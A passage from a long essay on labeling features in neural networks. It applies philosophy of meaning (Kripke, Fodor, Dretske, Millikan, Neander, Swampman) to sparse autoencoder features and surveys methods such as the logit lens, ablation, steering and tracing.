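Labelers have the same problem with features, and selecting examples by strength again makes it harder to solve. If the twenty strongest examples all mention greyhounds, the feature may respond only to greyhounds, or it may respond to all dogs but most strongly to greyhounds. Measuring more inputs shows which is true, but it may not settle the label. Suppose a feature's activation is 9 on greyhounds, 4 on other dogs, 2 on wolves and 0.5 on all other animals. Someone who ignores activations below 5 will label it "greyhound". With a cut-off of 3 the label is "dog", and with no cut-off it is "animal". The activations don't include a cut-off, and later layers may multiply them by their weights without applying one.

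A weighted list of concepts, like those of Oikarinen and Weng, can describe the activations without a cut-off, but several lists will fit them equally well. For dogs alone, "4 × dog + 5 × greyhound" and "9 × greyhound + 4 × dog of another breed" predict the same activation on every animal. Greyhounds are a kind of dog with something added in the first list and a separate category in the second. No test of the feature's activations could show which list is right.

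The researcher's choice of dictionary size also affects how specific the features are. If a model records three colours and three shapes, a small autoencoder might have six features, one for each colour and each shape. A larger one might have nine, one for each combination, such as a red square. Both could reconstruct the model's activations, so a "red square" feature is weak evidence that the model itself represents red squares as a category.

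### Preferring natural properties

One way to exclude the stranger labels is to prefer simple or natural properties. In papers from 1983 and 1984, the philosopher David Lewis argued that some properties, such as being green, reflect real similarities between things, while others, such as being grue, do not. In his view, if two interpretations of a language fit its speakers' behaviour equally well, the one that assigns more natural properties to their words is correct. Kripke considers a similar reply to his sceptic, that addition is a simpler hypothesis than quus, and rejects it. Simplicity can help someone choose between hypotheses about a fact, but the sceptic doubts that there is any such fact. Lewis's proposal avoids this objection because it treats naturalness as part of what makes a word mean one thing rather than another, not merely as a clue to its meaning.

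According to the AI safety researcher John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis, the world has a structure that allows compact summaries, and many different learning systems will arrive at roughly the same ones, including the categories that people use. If that is true, a label that seems natural to people will usually suit a network as well.

The evidence from features is mixed. Clear and frequent features tend to recur when researchers retrain an autoencoder from a different starting point, as the hypothesis would suggest. But other features apply to the sort of set that a preference for natural properties is meant to rule out. Xu and Tenenbaum explain that children who expect nouns to name whole categories will never consider "all dogs except Labradors". Feature absorption produces similar categories, such as words beginning with L except "lion". A labeler who considered only natural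 categories would mislabel such a feature.

Which properties are natural also depends on the learner. A language model learns from strings of text, in which shared letters are as real a pattern as shared subject matter. Quine remarks that a linguist who translates "gavagai" as "rabbit" assumes that the speaker is enough like us to have a short word for rabbits. That is a fair assumption about another person, but *Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky et al., 2024) argues that people have less reason to make it about an AI system, which doesn't share their bodies or experiences. It is therefore sensible to start with natural labels, provided that the labeler then tests the unnatural ones.

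### Running more inputs

Researchers can run a network on any text they like, whereas Kripke's sceptic has only a speaker's past to go on. They can use a sentence containing "coffin" to test whether a feature responds to "coffee" or to "coff", and a long text about tea to test whether the feature responds to something different after 128 tokens. But they can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs. Llama 3.1 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so there are more than 10⁶⁵³ different texts of 128 tokens.

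Anyone labeling a feature also has to think of the right label before testing it. Räz describes a method that labels the neurons of an image network by choosing the best match from a fixed set of concepts. He objects, following the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, that the best hypothesis in a limited set may still be false. The same objection applies to a language model that tests only the labels it has proposed. Räz recommends combining methods that are likely to fail in different ways. For example, one method starts from pictures the user has chosen to illustrate a concept, while another computes an artificial picture that activates a neuron as strongly as possible. If both point to the same concept, the evidence is better than from either alone, though Räz accepts that it will never be conclusive.

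Learned patterns sometimes break down just outside the range of the examples. In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) apply Kripke's argument to language models. They compare a model's training data to a speaker's finite history of using a word, and argue that success on any finite set of test problems can't establish that the model has learned a general rule. In one experiment, they trained small models to add numbers up to a certain length, then tested them on longer ones.

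| Model | Longest numbers in training | Correct within that length | One or two digits longer | Three or four digits longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM-135M | 6 digits | 94.7% | 15.9% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15 digits | 94.4% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Lucie-7B | 30 digits | 98.6% | 13.6% | 2.3% |

After the Llama model had additional training on the structure of numbers, a simple classifier could read the last digit of the sum from the model's internal state 85 per cent of the time, up from 13 per cent. But the model still got only 0.1 per cent of the longest sums right. Other changes helped more. When the researchers gave a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters explicit information about which digits line up, its accuracy on the longest numbers rose from zero to 34 per cent.

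In another experiment, larger models received a step-by-step rule for addition and instructions to write out each step. Qwen3-32B got 90 of 100 five-digit sums right, but it carried out the rule correctly in only 24 of those 90.

These results concern whole models, not features, and they don't confirm the sceptic's argument. His question would remain even if a model added every pair of numbers correctly, and a model that fails on long numbers may just be making mistakes. But the results show that rivals like quus aren't always far-fetched. "Adds numbers of up to 15 digits" is a much better description of the Llama model than "adds numbers", although someone who tested the model only on short numbers would have no reason to choose the better description.

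### What a complete record would leave open

Kripke's discussion of dispositions suggests that a feature's entire response profile, even if a researcher could measure it, would not be enough to establish the feature's meaning. On the dispositional theory of meaning, a person means addition by "plus" if she is disposed to answer any addition problem with the sum. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three objections that the sceptic makes to this theory.

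The sceptic first points out that people's dispositions are finite. Some numbers are too long for anyone to add in a lifetime, so a function that equals addition for shorter numbers and 5 for longer ones would fit everything a person is disposed to say. This is less of a problem for features, because a network can process only texts up to a certain length. A feature's complete response profile would therefore cover every input the network could receive.

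The other two objections apply to features in full. The first is that people can be disposed to make systematic mistakes. If someone reliably answers 10 to 6 + 5, 11 to 6 + 6 and 12 to 6 + 7, we would normally say that she means addition but gets some sums wrong. If her answers determined her meaning, she would instead mean some other function, for which those answers are right. The last objection is that we can learn from a disposition only what she will say, while what she means by "plus" is supposed to determine what she ought to say. Many philosophers deny that meaning creates such obligations. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, almost all of them accept that a meaningful expression has correct and incorrect uses, and the sceptic's argument needs only this weaker claim. The entry also quotes Paul Boghossian's observation that the argument doesn't depend on what has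 the content, so it would apply to anything said to have content.

A researcher who uses the label "coffee" only to predict activations can ignore this argument. It matters to someone who claims that the feature represents coffee, because even a complete record of how the feature responds to inputs would not show whether its activation on "coffin" was correct or a mistake.

Kripke gives much the same answer to the suggestion that a machine could embody addition. Any actual machine is finite, and its wires can melt or its gears can slip. Whether an output counts as a malfunction depends on what the designer intended, and a different designer might have wanted that output. Engineers chose how to train Llama and the autoencoder, but nobody decided which words the "coff" feature should fire on, so the feature has no designer in this sense.

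## When a feature can be said to be wrong

On the simplest theory of content, an internal state represents whatever causes it, so a feature can never be wrong. Suppose a "horse" feature in an image network also fires on a photograph of a cow at night. Most people would call this a mistake, but on this theory the feature represents "horse or cow at night", and the photograph does show a cow at night. Anything else that activated the feature would become part of what it represents in the same way.

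Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, because the theory produces contents with an "or" in them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* traces its best-known form to a 1984 paper by Jerry Fodor. An obvious repair is to count only the causes that operate in good conditions, such as daylight and a clear view. Fodor objected that the state might then represent "horse in daylight". Even if the state represents "horse" in daylight, that doesn't explain why it would still represent "horse" in the dark, as it must to be wrong about the cow.

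### Indicators and dependent causes

Fred Dretske tried to build content out of a stricter relation than causation, which he called indication. An occurrence of a state *R* indicates a condition *C* if *C* holds and

$$P(C \mid R) = 1$$

as long as certain background conditions stay the same. In one of his examples, a ringing doorbell indicates that someone is at the door, because nothing else in that neighbourhood rings doorbells. If squirrels began to ring them, a ring would no longer indicate a visitor.

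A state can't indicate something that isn't the case, so indication alone doesn't explain errors. In *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), Dretske suggested that a state gets its content while someone is learning a concept, when it occurs only with the right things, and that it can occur mistakenly later. Fodor objected that a cow at night would also have caused a learner's "horse" state during the learning period if one had appeared, so the state indicated "horse or cow at night" from the start. The same objection applies to training data, because a training set without cows at night doesn't show that a feature learned to represent only horses.

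Fodor's own answer, first published in *Psychosemantics* (1987), is to compare the causes with one another. A set of reading notes, *meaning and mental representation 24* (2007), gives the example of shrews that make someone think "mouse". Shrews cause that thought only because mice do, but mice would still cause it if shrews didn't. Fodor called this asymmetric dependence, so the thought represents mice. By the same test, the feature represents horses if cows at night activate it only because horses do.

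A researcher could try this on a network by adjusting the weights until the feature stopped responding to horses, checking whether it still responded to cows at night, and then doing the reverse. But many adjustments would stop the feature's response to horses, and some would leave its response to dark animal shapes intact, so the result may depend on which one she chose. Also, horses activate the feature only through patterns of pixels, so those patterns might be better candidates for its content than horses are. Fodor discussed the equivalent problem for patterns of sensory stimulation.

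The test might give a clearer result for the "coff" feature in Llama 3.1 8B. If "coffee" and "coffin" both activate it through their first four letters, neither response depends on the other, and firing on "coffin" isn't a mistake.

### One concept that misfires

Wentworth and Petersen (2025), in *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, argue that research on features has mostly ignored this problem. In the post, a dialogue with the philosopher Steve Petersen, Wentworth imagines an image generator that works by removing noise from pictures and has a direction for horses. Given a noisy picture of a cow at night, the network activates this direction and cleans up the picture as if it showed a horse. A researcher who collected the activating inputs would find pictures of horses and of cows at night, and might conclude that the direction is polysemantic. Wentworth points out that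 it could instead stand for horses alone and sometimes activate by mistake.

No list of activating inputs can show which of these is true, because both descriptions fit the same list:

| Input | Does the feature activate? | If it represents "horse" | If it represents "horse or cow at night" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horse by day | Yes | Correct | Correct |
| Cow by day | No | Correct | Correct |
| Cow at night | Yes | Mistake | Correct |

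More inputs would add rows, but the second column would always be the same for both contents. In general, let *A* be the set of inputs that activate a feature and *C* the extension of any label at all. Then

$$A = (C \setminus M) \cup E$$

where *M* contains the inputs in *C* that fail to activate the feature and *E* contains those outside *C* that do activate it. This is true of every label, however silly, if we are willing to call everything in *M* and *E* a mistake. Preferring the label with the fewest mistakes doesn't help, because that is always the label that covers exactly the inputs in *A*, and on that label the feature never errs.

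The usual tests of labels implicitly treat a mismatch between a label and a neuron's activations as an error in the label. Huang and colleagues, for example, counted it against a label whenever the neuron failed to fire on an input that fit the label. That is right if the label is a prediction of the neuron's activations, but it doesn't settle whether a "days of the week" neuron that doesn't fire on "Thursday" has a bad label or is a bad detector of days.

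Petersen is less sure how the idea carries over to language models. He says a model that writes that the earth is flat may be predicting the next token well and be wrong only by its readers' standards, as Wikipedia would be if it said the same. He and Wentworth want a sense in which an internal state can be wrong by its own standards.

### What a state was selected for

Teleosemantics is the best-developed attempt to supply such a standard. It ties content to function, in the sense in which the heart's function is to pump blood. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) explains that most supporters take a thing's function to be what evolution, or a similar process, selected it for. Hearts also make a thumping noise, but they were selected because they pumped blood. A diseased heart still has that function, so it can fail to perform it. Similarly,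 a state could have the function of occurring when horses are present, and it could malfunction by occurring in response to a cow at night.

Dretske later adopted a version of this view, on which a state represents what it has the function of indicating. Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander developed it differently, and their disagreement affects what a labeler should look for. Both discuss a frog that shoots out its tongue at anything small, dark and moving. Millikan starts with the part of the frog that uses the visual signal, its prey-catching system, which fed the frog's ancestors. She then asks what had to be true, when the signal occurred, for the system to feed them in its usual way. There had to be food where the frog snapped, so she concludes that the signal represents frog food.

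Neander starts with the part that produces the signal. Evolution can select a visual system only for responses that system can produce, and a frog's eyes can't detect nutritional value. The signal therefore represents something small, dark and moving. Millikan would call it a mistake when the frog snaps at a passing plastic pellet, but Neander would not. She would still count it as an error when a frog with brain damage snaps at an experimenter's hand.

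Paul Pietroski objects to Millikan's view with an invented case. The kimu are colour-blind animals until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that responds to red. They enjoy the sight of red, so they climb a hill each morning to see the sunrise, and this happens to keep them away from predators called snorf, which hunt in the valley at dawn. The mutation spreads only for that reason. Millikan's theory implies that the state represents the absence of snorf, even if no living kimu has ever seen one, and Millikan accepts this. The state represents red according to Neander's theory.

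The classifier that learned about wolves from photographs taken in snow could be a real case of the same kind. Suppose one of its features responds to snow, and training kept the feature because it helped the network answer "wolf" correctly. If the feature then responds to a husky in a snowy garden, it is right on Neander's theory, because it represents snow, but wrong on Millikan's, because it represents wolves. A researcher applying Neander's theory would measure which properties of the input the feature is sensitive to. Applying Millikan's would also require tracing which later parts of the network use the activation, and working out what had to be true of the training photographs for that use to succeed.

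### What gradient descent selects for

Most supporters of teleosemantics allow functions to come from learning as well as from evolution. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, point out that Nicholas Shea's version includes learning, design and any process in which feedback stabilizes successful behaviour, so it can cover trained networks. But gradient descent, the standard training method, is an odd kind of selection because it repeatedly adjusts a single set of weights, whereas evolution keeps some variants and loses others. Justin Garson's looser notion of selection, which requires only that some things last while others don't, fits better. It fits especially well when training also shrinks every weight slightly at each step, as it often does, because a connection then lasts only if the rest of the training keeps rebuilding it.

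At each step, the network processes a batch of examples and the training program computes the loss. The program then works out how a small change in each weight would alter the loss, and moves the weight the other way if the loss would rise. Take a weight *w* that affects the loss only through the activation *a* of a "horse" direction. Its change is

$$\Delta w = -\eta \sum_i \frac{\partial L_i}{\partial a_i}\,\frac{\partial a_i}{\partial w}$$

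where *i* runs over the examples in the batch, $L_i$ is the loss on example *i*, and η sets the size of the step. The first factor in the sum is negative if more activation on that example would lower the loss, and positive if it would raise the loss. The second factor is the effect of the weight on the activation.

More activation usually lowers the loss on photographs of horses, so training on them adjusts the weights to make the feature fire. A photograph of a cow at night has the opposite effect. If the feature's response to both kinds of photograph depends on the same weights, and there are a hundred photographs of horses for every one of a cow at night, the horse photographs will mostly outweigh the others and the feature will keep firing on both.

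This suggests defining a misfire as a feature activating on a kind of input where training was pushing its activation down. To check for one, a researcher would need the training data and saved copies of the model from different stages of training. At each stage, she would compute ∂*L*/∂*a* on the cows at night. If the values were consistently positive, "horse" would be the better label and the cows would be mistakes. If they were negative, grouping the cows with the horses helped lower the loss. She could do this with the Pythia models that Heap and colleagues used, because their developers published the data and the intermediate copies, but not with Llama 3.1, because Meta didn't release its training data.

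If the training data contained no cows at night, however, training neither rewarded nor penalized the feature for activating on them. A commenter on Wentworth and Petersen's post raises the same problem for brains, since perhaps none of a person's ancestors ever saw a cow at night. The commenter suggests looking at future selection instead. If further experience would stop the brain region from responding to such cows, the response was a malfunction. Otherwise, the region is a working detector of horses and of cows at night. A researcher could test this in a model by continuing its training, but she would have to choose the new data, and the result might depend on her choice.

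It is also unclear how to describe what training selected a direction for. A direction in a language model might activate on a passage about riding lessons and raise the probability of words such as "saddle", which lowers the loss because those words tend to follow. Training could be said to have selected the direction for tracking horses, for predicting the next token or for lowering the loss. Neander found the same difficulty in biology. In an example the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy repeats, a gene changes the shape of an antelope's hemoglobin, which improves its oxygen uptake. The antelope can then graze on higher ground, which leaves it better fed and more likely to survive. Evolution selected the gene for all of these effects.

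Lowering the loss is the least informative description of a direction's function, because every useful direction does that, just as every adaptation helps an animal survive or reproduce. Predicting the next token is almost as general, although the particular words predicted can distinguish one direction from another. This description is close to Millikan's approach, since it concerns what later layers do with the activation. Saying that the direction's function is to track horses is closer to Neander's. But a language model receives only text, and its loss is the same whether a riding lesson described in that text took place or a novelist made it up. Training therefore rewarded at most a response to passages about horses.

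By this standard, the "coff" feature's activation in sentences about coffins may not be an error. Suppressing the feature made Llama write "casket" instead of "coffin". Both words fit a sentence about a funeral, but "coffin" is common in such sentences, so the activation probably helps the model predict text about funerals. If it also helped during training, training favored it. The evidence for this is weak, because it comes from one sentence under strong suppression.

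### Features that someone fitted afterwards

All of this assumes that the model's training produced the direction. But researchers fit a sparse autoencoder's features after that training, to reconstruct the model's activations. If such a feature has a selected function, it may have that function in the autoencoder and not in the model. A first-letter feature that does not activate on "lion" because of absorption is doing what the autoencoder's training favors, though the model may still represent that "lion" begins with L.

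A commenter on *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* distinguishes two possible explanations for a "cat" feature that also fires on raccoons. The model's own cat detector may confuse the two animals, or the detector may be accurate and the autoencoder may have distorted it. A researcher could start by checking whether the model then treats the raccoon as a cat. She could also compute the derivative of the loss along the autoencoder's direction at earlier stages of training. But a random direction would normally have a non-zero derivative too, so finding one wouldn't prove that training had built the autoencoder's direction.

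Even a direction that came from the model's training may have no function of its own. Another commenter asks whether training puts any pressure on a single component, since a network could recognise objects perfectly with components for "horse or night cow or submarine", as long as it had enough of them in the right arrangement. Suppose one feature activates at 1 on horses and on cows at night, and a second activates at 1 only on cows at night. A later layer that subtracts the second from the first gets 1 for horses and 0 for cows. The network always distinguishes the two animals, and nothing in training would push the first feature to stop firing on cows. Someone who called the first feature a faulty horse detector would misunderstand how the network works.

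### Peaches and orange round things

Fodor's main objection to teleosemantics was that functions are too indeterminate to fix content. If the small, dark, moving things in the frog's habitat were always flies, snapping at such things was as useful as snapping at flies, so natural selection would not have favored a fly detector over a detector of small, dark, moving things.

The standard reply returns to the heart, whose pumping and thumping always occurred together. Only the pumping helped animals survive, so we can say that evolution selected hearts for pumping. Neander points out that this doesn't settle the frog's case, because the prey's visible properties triggered the tongue and its nutritional value fed the frog, so both played a part.

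Martínez makes the problem precise in *Teleosemantics and Indeterminacy* by imagining a creature called Democritus, whose detector switches on whenever something orange and round is nearby and causes him to eat it. Most orange round things in his surroundings are peaches. Suppose he meets ten orange round things. Nine are peaches, each of which raises his fitness by 10 units, and the tenth is inedible and lowers it by 1. (The numbers are invented.) Suppose also that all the peaches he meets are orange and round.

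| Description of the detector | Correct activations | Mistaken activations | Total benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detects peaches | 9, worth 90 | 1, costing 1 | 89 |
| Detects orange round things | 10, worth 89 | 0 | 89 |

The total is the same under either description because the events are the same and only their names have changed. If the benefit explains why Democritus's species has the detector, it explains this equally well under both descriptions. The same argument applies to a network's loss, because the loss is an average over training examples and calling an activation a mistake doesn't change any number in that average.

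Martínez proposes to construct the content from the many candidates instead of choosing one. He looks for a cluster of properties that the detector relied on and that go together for a causal reason, as being orange, round and nourishing do in peaches. Bergman (2024), in *Living with semantic indeterminacy*, thinks teleosemantics can accept some indeterminacy. A theory may leave a state with several candidate contents and still exclude most others. That would be a sensible way to report many labels, with "horse" and "horse-shaped animal" accepted and "submarine" excluded. But the candidates differ on statues of horses, so a researcher still couldn't tell whether the feature is wrong about one.

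### Swampman

Donald Davidson's Swampman thought experiment, from 1987, is the best-known objection to theories that base content on history. An accident in a swamp produces an exact physical copy of Davidson. The copy talks as Davidson would, and his friends notice no difference. But it has no evolutionary past and has learned nothing, so according to teleosemantics none of its brain states represents anything.

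Some philosophers reply that our intuitions about Swampman are unreliable. Dretske imagines that a storm in a junkyard happens to assemble a copy of his old car, except that the part resembling a fuel gauge doesn't move with the fuel level. Nobody designed that part to do anything, so it isn't failing at anything, though we may be tempted to call it broken. Millikan and Neander argue that a state could look just like a belief without being one, as a liquid could look and taste just like water without being water. Shea, as Landau and Keren report, grants that Swampman's states have no settled content at first, but holds that they acquire it as he learns from feedback.

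Copying a network's weights to another computer doesn't create a Swampman, because the copied weights still came from training. The random networks of Heap and colleagues are a closer match. Teleosemantics implies that their features have no selected function and therefore can't be wrong about anything, which seems correct. The same conclusion is harder to accept for a random network whose weights happened to match a trained network's exactly. That network would also turn the cow into a horse, and knowing where its weights came from wouldn't help a user predict what it would do next.

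### Errors as bad predictions

A commenter on Wentworth and Petersen's post defines error without appealing to history. Under this definition, a horse neuron's activation on a cow at night is mistaken if and only if it leads to bad predictions, for example about what a flashlight would reveal. An observer who confidently expects a horse and then sees a cow was wrong. But if the observer expects brown fur and black-and-white spots with equal probability, "horse or cow at night" may be an accurate description of what the neuron means. The commenter objects to teleosemantics because people can be right or wrong about things that made no difference to their ancestors' survival, such as whether a light in the sky is a star or a comet. Wentworth presents teleosemantics as one way to tackle the problem, not necessarily the right one.

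To use this definition, a researcher would compare the loss on the text or image that follows an activation with the loss when she sets the feature to zero:

$$\Delta = L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{normal}}$$

If Δ is positive, the activation improved the prediction. Suppose a story mentions a large animal in a dark field, a language model's "horse" feature activates, and a later sentence contains the word "udder". The model gives that word a probability of 0.02 with the feature active and 0.2 with the feature set to zero. In natural logarithms, the loss is 3.9 in the first case and 1.6 in the second, so Δ is −2.3 and the activation made the prediction worse.

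One such result isn't enough, because even a good forecast sometimes turns out badly. If half the animals in stories like this are cows, a model that gives horses and cows equal probability has made no mistake, whichever animal appears. The researcher would have to average Δ over many stories and check whether the model's probabilities match how often each animal appears. If the feature's activation on cows at night regularly made predictions worse, that would be a reason to label it "horse" and call the cows errors. If it made no difference or helped, the longer label would be better.

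This measurement doesn't require a record of the model's training, and it works on an autoencoder's features as well as the model's own directions. It has two weaknesses. A bad prediction may come from later layers misusing a good activation, so the researcher has to know what those layers do with it. A good prediction can also be a false statement. When a model continues an essay by someone who thinks the earth is flat, predicting more false statements lowers its loss, so any feature that helps it do so will count as correct.

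## What a feature does in the rest of the network

Judging a feature by the predictions it leads to requires knowing what later layers do with its activation. Some interpretability researchers go further and propose, following Wittgenstein, that a feature's meaning is its use. On this view, a label should describe what the feature's activation causes in later layers and in the output, and the top activating examples are only clues to those effects.

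### Features that no list of inputs explains

Many parts of an ordinary computer program have nothing to do with the subject of the input. A program that repeats an instruction ten times keeps count in a variable, which goes from 1 to 10 whether the program is sorting names or adding prices. Someone who collected the inputs on which the counter reached 10 would find nothing in common among them, but anyone who read the program would understand the counter. A network could have features of this kind. Features that respond to an item's position in a list are easier to label, because the list is in the text. But if a feature counted steps within a single pass through the layers, nothing in the text would correspond to it.

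A more realistic case comes from small Pythia models. In a sentence such as "The keys that the man holds are old", the model has to choose "are" to agree with "keys", although "man" is closer. Some autoencoder features seem to carry the noun's number to the verb, but their top activating examples suggest something narrower. Suppose such a feature's strongest examples are all about tools. It will be labeled "tools", although in this circuit it only makes a plural verb more likely. Both descriptions can be right, because a feature may have different jobs in different circuits, which a single label for the whole network doesn't account for.

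The proposal also rests on a regress argument. Suppose someone explains how a network recognises Arabic by pointing out that it has an Arabic feature. This identifies where the network records the information but not how it got there. The feature might need only Arabic letters to activate, in which case it will also fire on Persian, or it might depend on grammar, in which case it will not. On the output side, the explanation leaves out why activating the feature would amount to understanding Arabic. If some other component has to understand the activation, the same problem arises for that component. The explanation therefore has to end with components that simply do something when the activation rises.

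This argument counts against the idea that having a feature for a concept is the same as understanding the concept. It doesn't show that the feature fails to represent Arabic, or that only its use could make it represent Arabic. A teleosemanticist would say that the feature's history also helps determine what it represents.

Some of a system's knowledge may have no corresponding feature, so even a complete list of labeled features would leave it out. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that a system can have knowledge tacitly, in how it is disposed to behave, without any internal item that represents it. AlphaZero, a chess program from DeepMind, may choose a move because a search through many possible continuations favored it. The choice comes from the whole search, and there may be no number inside the program that represents the reason.

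### A network that draws giraffes

Critics of sparse autoencoders have imagined a network with sixty layers that draws animals on request. The first thirty layers turn the request into fifty numbers, such as furriness, size and length of tail. The last thirty draw an animal that fits these numbers. These later layers have no separate procedure for giraffes, and they would draw a unicorn if someone set the fifty numbers by hand to describe one, even if the training data contained no unicorns.

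An autoencoder trained on one of the later layers might still learn a "giraffe" feature. Each request names one animal, so a dictionary with a feature for each animal can reconstruct the layer's state from one active feature, while a dictionary of shape variables needs up to fifty active features. A larger dictionary might also have a "fat giraffe" feature.

This feature would pass most tests of a label. It would fire on requests for giraffes and on nothing else, and amplifying it would make the network draw something more like a giraffe. But the drawing layers use only the shape variables. If **u**ₖ is the direction in which the layer records shape variable *k*, and the "giraffe" feature has direction **d** and activation *f*, then the feature changes that variable by

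$$f\,(\mathbf{u}_k\cdot\mathbf{d})$$

Half the normal activation would therefore produce an animal with a neck about halfway between the average length and a giraffe's. The label "giraffe" predicts a good deal about the network, but the label "neck length" better explains how the network draws.

The example may misrepresent autoencoders for language models. The imaginary network has only one task, whereas a language model has many and performs few of them at once. An autoencoder with a limited number of features might do better to use fifty for shapes than a thousand for animals, and leave the rest for Latin grammar and computer code. We don't know how often this happens in practice, and it depends on the size of the dictionary.

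### Four ways to measure use

The cheapest method calculates a feature's direct effect on the output. In the last step of a language model, the final state goes through a table of weights, the unembedding, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score called a logit. A further calculation turns the logits into probabilities. Each layer adds its results to a running total, the residual stream, so part of what a feature contributes reaches the last step unchanged. Researchers can therefore apply the unembedding $W_U$ to the feature's direction:

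$$\mathbf{w} = W_U\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(\mathbf{d}_i)$$

LayerNorm is the rescaling that the model normally applies before this step. The highest numbers in **w** belong to the tokens the feature promotes. If an activation raises the logit of "coffee" by 2 and leaves that of "tea" unchanged, the odds of "coffee" against "tea" are multiplied by *e*², or about 7.4. This calculation, called the logit lens, requires no input text, but it leaves out everything later layers do with the feature.

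*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) applies the same idea to both a feature's input and its output. Comparing the encoder's weights for a feature with the model's token embeddings shows which input tokens should activate the feature. In Llama 3.1 8B, many features in the early layers had a coherent group of input tokens, but almost none did after the first third of the model. Almost no features at the start of the model had a coherent group of promoted tokens, but more than half of those in the final layer did. These shares depend on the chosen cut-offs, though moderate changes to the cut-offs left the overall pattern much the same.

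Ablation tests such a calculation by removing the feature during an actual run. The researcher subtracts the feature's contribution from the layer's state **h** and lets the model continue:

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} - f_i\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Liu and Deng removed each of 100 selected features per layer on the prompt that activated it most, and measured the change in the logit of the token it was supposed to promote most. For comparison, they removed a feature of similar size that was active at the same place but whose promoted tokens formed no coherent group. Removing the selected feature had the larger effect in 88 to 100 per cent of the pairs, depending on the model and layer. The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1 for the selected features and between 0.02 and 0.13 for the comparison features.

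Ablation applies only where the feature is already active, but steering can also show what the feature would do elsewhere. A researcher might add the feature at five times the highest activation in the prompt and read what the model writes.

Tracing follows a feature's connections to later parts of the network. Suppose a later feature *j* activates according to how far the state extends along a direction **e**ⱼ. The direct contribution of feature *i* is then

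$$c_{ij} = f_i\,(\mathbf{e}_j\cdot\mathbf{d}_i)$$

If an early "plural noun" feature has an activation of 4 and the product of the two directions is 0.5, it adds 2 to the input of feature *j*. When other layers separate the two features, researchers usually replace **e**ⱼ with a gradient, which measures how much a small change in the state would alter the later feature. They keep the largest contributions and then ablate them to check the estimate.

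Tracing can also reveal a role that isn't tied to particular tokens, such as influencing how attention layers move information between tokens. How much one token receives from another depends on the receiving token's query and the other token's key, both of which are lists of numbers. Liu and Deng calculate how each feature changes the queries and keys in the next layer. They point out that a feature may have a precise effect on this movement of information even when neither its input tokens nor the tokens it promotes make sense to a reader.

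*From Activation to Intervention* (Gu, Beattie and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of tracing in DINOv3, an image network that represents each small patch of a photograph separately and also has a summary of the whole image. For each of 128 summary features, the researchers used gradients to find the patch features that contribute to it. In one case, these included features for the presence of an object, its colour and its shape. Steering the 32 most important patch features together changed the target feature more selectively than moving the patches along the gradient. The meaning of a summary feature may therefore be easier to see in its components than in the photographs that activate it.

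### Labels written from outputs

A labeler can describe a feature by its effects instead of the examples that activate it. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* compares labels based on top activating examples with labels based on two lists of tokens. The first list comes from the logit lens and contains the 50 tokens the feature promotes most and the 50 it suppresses most. For the second, the researchers amplified the feature on 32 random prompts and recorded the tokens whose logits changed most on average. GPT-4o mini then wrote a label from each list.

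The researchers then tested every label in two ways. In the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature according to the label and five that should not. The label passed if the feature's average activation was higher on the first five, a lenient standard. In the output test, the researchers steered the feature and two randomly chosen ones, and had the steered model write twelve short texts for each. A language model then had to pick the set that matched the label, with a one-in-three chance of guessing correctly.

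Labels from examples usually did better than labels from the token lists on the input test but worse on the output test, with some gaps as large as 15 to 30 percentage points. Labels that drew on all three sources generally beat any single source on both tests. The one exception, on the input test, was a more elaborate method that wrote several labels from examples and kept the best. The researchers describe their output test as fairly noisy, but the pattern appeared in four language models and for both neurons and autoencoder features.

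The inputs that activate a feature and the words it promotes can together suggest a role that neither suggests alone. One feature activates mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance, and it promotes words related to war. Its likely role is to help produce phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

The researchers compared two labels for each of 100 Gemma features, an input label from the examples and an output label from the logit lens. The two labels had much the same meaning for 41 features. For 23, they described different but complementary aspects. For another 23, the output label was a more general version of the input label, and for the remaining 13, the two had no clear relation. All the labels had already passed both tests, so disagreement may be more common among features in general.

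The output labels also helped the researchers find inputs that activate features. They took 1,850 features that had never activated in Neuronpedia's data and wrote prompts based on the tokens each one promotes or suppresses. With about 1,600 prompts per feature, they activated 62 per cent of the features from the residual stream, but only 9 per cent of those from another part of the layers. Most of the successful prompts contained a single token after the start marker. Such prompts are very unlike ordinary text, but they show that "dead" features may be inactive only because the dataset lacks the inputs that activate them.

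### Responding to a concept and producing it

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) distinguish input features, which mainly record patterns in the text so far, from output features, which mainly affect what the model writes next. They found that features chosen by the inputs that activate them are often the wrong ones to amplify to change what a model writes. For example, amplifying a feature that fires on the word "hair" may not make the model write about hair.

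They give each feature two scores, both based on the 20 tokens it promotes most according to the logit lens. The input score is the share of the feature's strongest activating tokens that are on this list. To calculate the output score, the researchers steer the feature strongly on the prompt "In my experience," and look at the token on the list that the model then ranks highest. If this token has probability *p* and rank *r* in a vocabulary of |*V*| tokens, they calculate

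$$P = \left(1-\frac{r}{|V|}\right)p$$

The output score is *P* with steering minus *P* without it.

A feature in layer 8 of a Gemma 2 model has an input score of 0.82 and an output score of almost zero. It activates on "primary", and the logit lens also gives versions of "primary". Moderate steering had no relevant effect, while strong steering made the model repeat "school". The feature seems to record that the current word is "primary", which makes "school" a likely next word. A feature in layer 22 has a low input score and a high output score, and it promotes "hair". Steering with it at a suitable strength made the model write about a girl whose hair was a mess.

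Both features affect the output, but a label such as "the word 'primary'" describes what the layer 8 feature records, while one such as "the word 'hair'" describes what the layer 22 feature produces. A user couldn't tell this difference from the labels alone.

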